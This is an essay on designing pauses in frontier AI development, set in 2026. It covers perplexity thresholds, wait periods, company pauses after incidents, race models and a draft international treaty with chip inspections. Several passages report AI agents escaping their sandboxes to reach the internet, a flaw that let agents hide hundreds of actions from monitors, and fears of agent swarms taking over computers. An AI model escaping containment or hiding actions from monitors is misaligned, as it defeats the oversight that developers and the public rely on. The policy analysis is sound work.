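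In August 2026 OpenAI had early evidence that its model Astra might have reached the Critical level in hacking. It locked the model down and slowed some of its training. Senator Sanders then wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta asking for much more. He quoted old promises from all three companies to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, and told them, "That moment is here." Anthropic had weakened its promise in February, Semafor reported, so that it no longer had to pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Altman still planned to release Astra soon, according to Mowshowitz. A threshold set in advance can settle when a company has to act, but OpenAI and Sanders still disagreed about what OpenAI had to do.

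#### Perplexity

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes a measure that does not depend on any particular task. Researchers give a model text that it has not seen before and record the probability it assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next. If these probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

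For example, a model that gives two correct tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

OpenAI publishes the logarithm of this number, measured on its own computer code. The table shows Pachocki's figures. The third column gives the geometric mean of the probabilities, assuming the logarithms are natural, as is usual in this field.

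| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later OpenAI model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown, but Pachocki expects them to be transformative |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, and on what they must achieve before anyone goes past it. He argues that older tests stop being useful once models get nearly everything right, whereas perplexity has tracked progress since GPT-2. Perplexity is also a practical trigger because a model's predictions improve gradually during pretraining, so a company could watch the score and stop the run at the limit.

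The most serious weakness, which Pachocki admits, is that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without changing their perplexity, so a company could stay within the limit and still build a much more dangerous system through reinforcement learning. Nobody knows what abilities a given score will bring, either. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and Pachocki agrees that this was not clear in advance. Perplexity also has a minimum, because nobody can predict text perfectly, but researchers do not know what it is. Near that minimum, a tiny improvement in the score could come with a large gain in ability.

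Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Microsoft reported 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it could compare them only because it had OpenAI's test data and split text into tokens in the same way. Researchers at Google DeepMind say a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. A METR employee still thinks perplexity is a much better guide than computing power, because so much recent progress has come from using chips more efficiently. Perplexity would make a reasonable early warning if regulators also tested the finished models, and OpenAI wants other tests alongside it too. The limit would have failed if a model within it could do what the limit was meant to prevent.

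#### Accidents

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 mostly followed accidents. An accident persuades people who would dismiss a test score, but a pause that waits for one starts only after something has gone wrong. The next accident could also do far more damage than the last. Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

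A law that required a pause after a serious accident would also have to define which accidents were serious. In 2022, the United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later officials had not settled which incidents were serious enough to report, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A company that had to stop work after every serious incident would be tempted to call its incidents minor.

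### How long it should last

A fixed period is easy to understand and gives companies a date to plan for. But that date may arrive before the work is done, and then the fault the pause was meant to fix will probably reappear soon after developers resume.

Amodei's wait would apply to each significantly more capable model, so how much it slows companies depends on how fast they are building. If a company takes T days to build each model and then has to wait W days before using it to work on the next, it can build at most 365/(T + W) models a year.

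| Days to build each model | Models a year with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 4 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 30 | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3 |
| 7 | 52 | 17 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 365 | 24 | 6 | 4 |

For a company that needs 90 days to build a model, a 14-day wait like Anthropic's slows progress by about an eighth. If AI could build its own successor in a day, a 60-day wait would cut the number of models from 365 a year to six. This is why Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Samuel Hammond, a policy writer whom Mowshowitz quotes, drew a straight line through past release dates and got roughly one new frontier model a day by January 2027. That forecast now looks far too fast, but the wait would matter most at that kind of pace.

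The table shows the largest effect a wait could have. A company would lose less time in practice, because it could keep working with its staff and older models. The wait also limits how often models improve, but not how much each one improves. Because the proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", a company could avoid the wait by making a long series of small improvements. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had to wait, instead of with its immediate predecessor.

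Plan A would last much longer. The year 2040 is a little over 13 years away, within the 9.5 to 20 years that suited people alive today in the worked example based on Bostrom's model. That example used only illustrative numbers, so the match does not show that 2040 is the right date.

### What should end it

The Statement on Superintelligence has clear aims, but it doesn't say how many scientists would make up the broad consensus it requires for lifting a ban, or who counts as a scientist. In AI Impacts' latest survey, researchers were split almost evenly between preferring faster progress, slower progress and the current speed, so consensus on something as contentious as superintelligence could take decades. The ban might then become permanent without anyone choosing that. Public support could also come too easily, for instance after a few popular medical breakthroughs that had nothing to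 do with whether superintelligence was safe.

OpenAI would prefer a concrete technical milestone. Pachocki's example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Researchers could test such a tool on models with hidden goals. But such a narrow milestone doesn't cover theft or coups, so a pause could end with those dangers as great as before. A safety case is broader because the developer has to address every serious danger. Mowshowitz prefers it for American companies, although he thinks it would be harder to implement.

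The effect of a pause also depends on what happens if the deadline arrives before anyone has decided. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a proposed framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, to test frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests weren't finished in time. Under such a rule, an understaffed agency would let dangerous models through by being slow. Amodei's wait would also end automatically unless the agency extended it. Under OpenAI's thresholds, by contrast, a developer could not proceed until it had shown that its safeguards were sufficient.

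That is the safer default for anyone who takes the risk seriously, but it makes an endless pause more likely. A legislature could reduce that danger by voting on the pause regularly, say every two years, and publishing in advance what evidence would persuade it to allow a launch.

Someone also has to judge the evidence. Mowshowitz supports independent audits of the companies' risk reports but can't see how to stop a company from gaming them. He says Anthropic has written one safety document for a Californian law and another that describes what it really does. He also thinks the evaluators now working inside the companies lack the full employee-like access that the companies promised. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a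 company that broke it.

### What companies paused in 2026

Companies stopped some of their work in 2026, but never all of it. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI immediately barred its best models from research jobs in which they could run code or use tools with internet access. It let each job resume once that job was secure enough. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a broader slowdown in August, when the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

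OpenAI used those two weeks to look for weaknesses in its own research systems by attacking them, and to extend its automatic monitoring. If the monitors now flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. So even a two-week pause can lead to a lasting change that takes substantial computing power.

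In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It resumed training on 1 October but didn't announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their own sandboxes. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account, in which the agents found unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and restricted internet access before it resumed training.

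The September escape came only weeks after a pause in which OpenAI had strengthened the same kind of barrier. The August pause was either too short or ended before OpenAI had tested its new defences hard enough. It is also unclear how good the defences are now. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that, during an earlier review, they had found several other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

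Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, though no accident had prompted the delay. The Straits Times reports that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then. It also shifted staff to security and monitoring, put off full internal use of one frontier model, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because all US frontier companies are within a few months of each other.

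| Company | What stopped | How long | What continued | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Frontier models in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access | Varied by job | Other research | Each job met new security rules |
| OpenAI, August | RL on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Smaller training runs and tests | OpenAI judged its defences ready |
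| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* | Smaller training runs and tests | OpenAI judged that it had enough evidence |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Tests of its defences | Repairs and limits on internet access |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Sales of existing models, and safety work | Anthropic will decide in January |
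| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | No stated date | Development inside the company | Better detection of misuse |
| Anthropic, from November | Use of each new frontier model in capability research | 14 days per model | Safety research with the new model | The wait runs out |

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't check Anthropic's delay, because they never saw the original start date and won't see when training begins. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. But the article also gives a good reason to believe the delay is real. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it was putting off pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus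 also says that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Investors who read that had little reason to expect a longer delay.

Each company that paused decided for itself when to resume. OpenAI says its September pause hurt its competitive position, and it wants shared standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind. None of the 2026 pauses tested whether a company would stay paused for a year or obey an outsider who told it to keep waiting.

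### Critics who want more and critics who want less

In September Häggström compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing to 50. After reading the November essay, he said he should have written 85 instead of 50. He thinks the driver has to stop. He particularly objects that Amodei recommends that everyone wait 60 to 90 days but won't wait unless competitors do too. In his view, a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay this, whatever its rivals do.

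Häggström's moral principle is hard to dispute if Anthropic is on track to destroy the world. Amodei denies that it is, so the principle cannot settle their disagreement by itself. Anthropic would also achieve less by stopping alone if another company quickly took the lead.

Mowshowitz has moved closer to Häggström over the year. In August, Irving argued that nobody at a frontier laboratory should be working on capabilities at all, because the situation was so dangerous and because if one company stopped, others would find it easier to follow. Mowshowitz did not yet agree, but said he was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier. By the end of November he was publicly criticising the blogger Scott Alexander's case against stopping unilaterally. He also calls the standards Anthropic hopes others will copy "woefully inadequate". If he is right, it does little good for other companies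 to meet them.

Critics in the industry think the proposals go too far, or suspect the motives behind them. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", meaning an attempt to frighten politicians into passing rules that protect Anthropic from competition. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thinks Clark and Amodei are sincere. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) notes how convenient it would be for Anthropic if its competitors paused while Anthropic's existing products kept bringing in billions of dollars.

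Sincere people can still propose rules that benefit themselves, so it is more useful to ask whom each design would help. A halt on all frontier training would protect the leaders, because they could keep selling the best models and nobody could catch up. Amodei's wait might help a company in second place instead. If it applied only to models that advanced the frontier, that company could use its new models immediately and close the gap while the leader waited. His audits and embedded evaluators would burden small companies more, unless the law exempted them.

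According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. This is a fair criticism of any pause run by an official. A government that could decide which companies may use the most capable AI could favour its friends, or keep the technology for itself and use it to hold on to power. Giving the decision to an independent agency that must publish its reasons, and whose decisions can be appealed in court, would reduce this danger.

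Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, doubt the need to slow down. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues accept that there is evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but are less sure how much such automation will speed up AI development. They prefer measures that would be useful either way. For example, the Institute for Progress wants the United States and China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare ways of checking compliance, which is close to what the employees asked for in July. These preparations would do little harm if the acceleration fades, but if it continues, governments would still have to decide in advance what would make them use the guidelines and checks.

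## Whether companies and states would keep to a pause

If the United States stopped its companies from building more capable AI and China carried on, the danger would remain and the United States would lose its lead. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that an international treaty on safety "seems fanciful" to him. He would be right if racing were better for each government whatever the other did. That depends on how much governments fear losing control of superintelligence compared with losing the race.

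### When racing is the better choice

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, describe two states that each decide once whether to race or pause. A state gets 1 if it wins and keeps control of its AI, and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the advantage of winning. If the winner loses control, both states get −C. A state's expected payoff is

q[s − (1 − s)C] + (1 − q)[t(1 − W) − (1 − t)C]

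where q is its chance of winning, s is the chance that it would keep control of its own AI, and t is the chance that its rival would. In the paper, a state that pauses is certain to keep control, while a state that races has an 85% chance.

Suppose the states are equally capable and the winner takes everything (W = 1). Each wins half the time if both make the same choice, but under one of the paper's settings, a state that races against a pausing rival wins about 82% of the time. Suppose also that C = 1, so a catastrophe is as far below losing as winning is above it. Racing against a pausing rival is then worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15), or about 0.57. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

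| C = 1 | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.06, 0.57 |
| **A races** | 0.57, 0.06 | 0.28, 0.28 |

A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 0.28, although each would get 0.50 if both paused.

If a catastrophe is five times as bad, the game changes.

| C = 5 | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.43, 0.08 |
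| **A races** | 0.08, −0.43 | −0.33, −0.33 |

A now does better by pausing if B pauses, but still does better by racing if B races. Each state will therefore do whatever it expects the other to do. If C rises to 10, A does better by pausing in both cases, though only slightly if B races (−1.04 for pausing against −1.08 for racing).

With these numbers, a state whose rival pauses does best to pause too once C passes 1.6. If the rival races, the state does best to pause only once C passes 8.9. This threshold is much higher because pausing alone cuts the state's own chance of winning from 50% to 18%. It lowers the overall chance of catastrophe only from 15% to 12%, since the rival will probably win anyway.

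Since nobody can look up a government's value of C, it helps to restate the thresholds as gambles. A leader whose C is above 1.6 would rather lose safely than take a 62% chance of victory with a 38% chance of catastrophe. If catastrophe means that everyone dies, most leaders would probably refuse that gamble. A leader whose C is above 8.9 would refuse even a 90% chance of victory with a 10% chance of catastrophe. A leader who expects defeat to mean conquest might accept that second gamble.

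The thresholds are lower if losing is less bad. With W at 0.7 instead of 1, they are about 0.8 and 5.9. A credible promise to share the benefits of superintelligence would therefore make a pause easier to keep.

A large lead makes a pause harder to keep in one respect. Suppose one state would win 90% of the time if both paused or both raced, and C is 2. The leader does better by pausing, whether or not its rival does. But the follower does better by racing, because that raises its chance of winning from 10% to 33%. Critics of American restraint fear this outcome, and it occurs in the model when the follower isn't very afraid of catastrophe.

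The paper's assumptions favour a pause. One is that pausing removes all the risk. If it cut the risk only from 15% to 10%, and racing gave the same advantage as before, pausing would be the best reply to the other state's pause only when C was above 6. In the model, one of the states also builds superintelligence in the end even if both pause, so the choice is between careful and careless development. The paper is an unreviewed preprint, and its authors include Aguirre, who has his own plan for limiting AI.

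A real race would also involve more than one decision. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models it as a series of moves by the United States and China. Pausing is much less dangerous than it would be if each state chose only once, provided that a state that pauses can notice its rival cheating in time and start again.

Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear a loss of control, which would raise C. They cite the warnings that scientists and company heads signed in 2023, and the safety institutes that several governments then founded. They also cite President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the trend is less steady than they suggest in the United States, where it matters most.

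### Why companies race

Companies have a similar problem, with more players. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, they put more into speed and the risk rises. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the number of firms is above or below that threshold.

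Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure the effect. Suppose N labs compete. Each gains from arriving early and from beating the others, but it counts only its own losses from a catastrophe that would ruin all of them. A lab will accept another month of delay only if the month cuts the industry's cumulative hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly an early arrival improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the share of the industry's future value that goes to the winner as a prize. With three labs, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, a racing lab would accept a month's delay only if it cut the hazard by at least about 0.083. If one rule bound all three labs, none could gain on the others, and together they would accept a month's delay that cut the hazard by 0.0025. A racing lab therefore requires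 about 33 times as large a cut in the hazard.

| Who slows down | Time from automated engineering to AI better than top experts | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, with three labs | 18 months | 75% |
| One of the three labs, almost to a stop | Differs between labs | 57% |
| All three, by at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| All three, under the best common rule | 69 months | 6% |

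The best common rule lowers a starting risk of 25% to about 4%. As in Gan's earlier papers, these figures are results of a scenario, not estimates of the real danger. He also chose κ to make the labs race at the speed he had assumed, so the model can't show that competition is why real companies hurry.

The second row bears on Häggström's complaint that Anthropic won't slow down alone. A fall from 75% to 57% would be an enormous benefit, though only about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. But Gan assumes each lab contributes a third of the danger. I calculate from his figures that this assumption accounts for roughly 14 of the 18 points, and the rest comes from the other two labs slowing down in response. If most of the danger came from whichever lab arrived first, one lab's restraint would achieve much less.

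Labs would also race less if there were fewer of them. In Gan's model, the risk is 53% with two labs and 81% with four or five. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that merging firms can help in some circumstances, as can limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public developer. But mergers would put superintelligence in fewer hands, which makes a coup easier.

In Gan's model, the race would stop without a speed limit if every lab published its discoveries immediately. No lab could get ahead, and each would have to take into account the full danger its research created, so they would all slow to the pace a common rule would set. But publication would also give the discoveries to foreign rivals and criminals, whom the model leaves out, so few governments would want to try it.

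An agreement among companies to limit how fast they develop AI could break competition law. The companies might succeed in defending the agreement, because US officials weigh the benefits of joint safety standards against any harm to competition. A law binding every company would avoid most of this uncertainty and stop companies from quietly dropping out.

### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft agreement by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and where Soares is president. It would put the United States and China in charge of a coalition that other countries could join. The two countries would form an executive council, and either could veto its decisions. A technical body would run inspections and adjust the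 limits.

The draft limits training by FLOP, the number of calculations it takes to make a model. It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the upper limit is below what companies had already used by 2025. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could use more than 10²³ FLOP to improve one. This limit matters because companies now make so much progress after pretraining.

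To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any individuals would be affected. Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models while inspectors watched. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory onwards and could limit their production.

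Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because that many would have to run continuously for two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But better methods have been cutting the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year. After three more years at that rate, 16 chips could train an equally capable model in about 27 days. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with research on better AI chips. Work on narrow systems, such as tools for medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue.

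Inspectors would interview researchers and keep track of where they worked. The draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. If a government received credible evidence of cheating, it could ask for an inspection of the suspected site, and the host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. But both members of the council, the United States and China, would first have to agree, so either could block an inspection of itself. Both countries would still use their own satellites and spies, and the technical body would give them everything it learned. Even so, the veto is a serious weakness in a treaty between rivals.

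Sanctions would be the first punishment for cheating. If these failed, the draft treaty would allow cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on the facilities. Scher and colleagues point to the cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010 and the air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons. Bombing a Chinese or American data centre could start a nuclear war, so neither country could rely on that threat against the other. Each would stay in the treaty mostly because it knew that if it resumed the race, the other would too. They could strengthen this deterrent by installing switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's chips, as Scher and colleagues suggest.

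### What inspectors could check today

Inspectors enforcing a treaty would have to catch cheating before the cheater gained much from it. In Gan's model, a lab that secretly gained three months on two equal rivals would raise its chance of winning from 33% to 39%, and a lab that gained a year would raise it to 55%. Inspectors wouldn't need to find every violation immediately, but taking a year to find one would be too long.

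| What inspectors would check | Could they do it today? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres with 100,000 AI chips | Yes | Their size and power use give them away |
| Data centres with 10,000 chips | Probably | Intelligence agencies can look for them |
| Clusters of fewer than 100 chips | Often not | They are small and use little power |
| Production of new chips | Mostly | A few firms make the essential parts, though China is building its own supply chain |
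| Whether chips are switched off | Yes, on site | Inspectors can measure power use and install cameras |
| Whether chips are training a model or only running one | Partly | Training usually needs faster connections between chips |
| What a running model is working on | Not reliably | Inspectors would have to understand its work without seeing users' secrets |
| Research by a small secret team | No | It may need only a few people and ordinary computers |

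The chip industry is the main reason for optimism about compliance. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. Taiwan would need a special arrangement because China does not recognise its government, but it already lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities without belonging to the treaty that governs them.

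Chips that could report their own use securely would make inspections less intrusive. Scher and colleagues expected these to take two to five years to develop, so for now inspectors would have to visit the data centres. Military sites would be the hardest case, because the draft allows lighter checks there to protect secrets, and a government that wanted to cheat would naturally choose such a site.

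The seventh row has become more important since the authors wrote the draft. In August 2025 they judged that running existing models would do little to bring superintelligence closer, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Models now write most of Anthropic's code and help speed up its research. If a treaty signed today let companies run their best models freely, they could automate much of the research it was supposed to stop. To prevent that, inspectors would have to monitor what those models do, or governments would have to withdraw the models from research.

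Reinforcement learning is another difficulty, because much of it consists of running a model to produce many attempts at a task, which can look from outside like serving customers. Slow connections between chips would also hinder it less than they would hinder pretraining.

The United States and China could verify a halt to giant training runs fairly well if they both let inspectors in, but they couldn't yet verify a halt to all AI progress. A treaty might still be worth having if the remaining progress was slow, but each government would have to accept some doubt about whether the other was complying.

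### Where governments stand

The American government has so far preferred voluntary measures. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary evaluation of frontier models and early government access to them. On 29 September 2026, he and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, a team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee, but they accepted no penalties and no limit on the speed of AI development.

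Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because each company gains as much as before from arriving first. Better audits could still make companies take more care. In his model, raising the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the risk from 75% to 54%, even though the labs offset some of the added safety by racing faster. Adding a common speed limit lowers the risk to 4%.

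China and the United States have at least begun to talk. After Trump met President Xi in September, the American side announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November. Such talks can help when each side will pause only if it expects the other to, as in the second table, because they can show each side what the other fears. The two governments are still far from letting foreign inspectors into data centres.

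Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety in 2023, where 28 countries signed a declaration on the risk of catastrophe from frontier AI. It has been slower to legislate: the government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive one. A British law could not stop a race between American and Chinese companies, but Britain's experience of testing frontier models could be useful to an international inspectorate.

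Scher and colleagues admit that no government is ready to sign their treaty. They suggest that governments start by exchanging information and add stricter measures as trust grows. A register of large data centres would be a sensible early step, because each country could check the other's declarations against what it could see for itself.

### How a pause could do harm

A badly designed pause might be worse than no pause. Four of the possible side effects Bostrom lists would matter even if safety research went well.

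#### The work could move to worse developers

If only careful companies pause, their investors and staff can move to careless ones. A ban on commercial development might also leave military laboratories free to continue in secret, with fewer outsiders to notice mistakes. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause by the two countries would last perhaps two years before someone else caught up.

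These estimates are from 2025, but they are a good argument against a long pause by one country. They are weaker against a short pause that uses part of that country's lead to fix a known danger. A treaty that covered chips everywhere would leave careless developers with little computing power. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work. In 1994 several governments founded a centre that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills. The most serious form of this objection concerns secret military projects, which no treaty should exempt.

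#### Enforcement could create a surveillance state

Officials who track chips, read training code and interview researchers could use the same powers against their critics. Monitoring becomes more intrusive as it covers more people. Scher and colleagues put the number of researchers at top AI companies at about 5,000, but tens of millions of people may have some technical knowledge of AI. If methods improved until a home computer could train a dangerous model, governments would have to either monitor home computers or stop enforcing the pause.

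Supporters of the treaty reply that its ban on research is meant to prevent this, and that without a treaty a handful of people could end up controlling superintelligence. That would probably be a worse tyranny than one run by chip inspectors, but the inspectors could still do harm, especially in a country with no free press or independent courts. In the first few years, most of the monitoring could resemble nuclear inspection and affect few people outside the industry. It would become harder to limit the longer a pause lasted, which is a reason to set strict legal boundaries at the start and to prefer a shorter pause if that would be enough.

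#### A temporary halt could become permanent

The draft treaty has no end date, and either the United States or China could veto a change to its limits. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up its large chip clusters. The others could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. A government that benefited from the existing balance of power could therefore keep the pause going for reasons unrelated to safety.

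The authors suggest conditions for ending the pause, such as a research field that has solved alignment problems for years, but leave the details open. A fixed end date would prevent the pause from becoming permanent, but as the date approached, each country would expect the race to resume and would have a reason to prepare in secret. Regular votes on whether to continue would be better than a fixed deadline, provided that no government could keep the pause going forever by itself.

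Even a ban that lasted for centuries would be less final than extinction, because a later generation could still lift it.

#### A pause made too early could discredit later ones

If governments stopped AI development for two years and researchers learned little, voters would remember the lost medicines and profits. They might refuse a second pause when the danger was much greater. Leaders who had risked their reputations to support the first pause would also find it harder to ask for another.

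Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can predict when training will produce a dangerous model, so the only safe time to stop is before it seems necessary. Waiting also makes enforcement harder, because chips spread, governments build secret data centres, and once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. The changes since August 2025 support this last point.

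Both sides have a good argument, but the danger of acting too early is smaller than it was in 2023, because today's models give researchers much more to study. Governments can reduce the danger further by beginning with registers, inspections and tests of monitoring equipment, none of which requires a pause. If the inspections failed, governments would find out before asking the public to give up anything for a pause.
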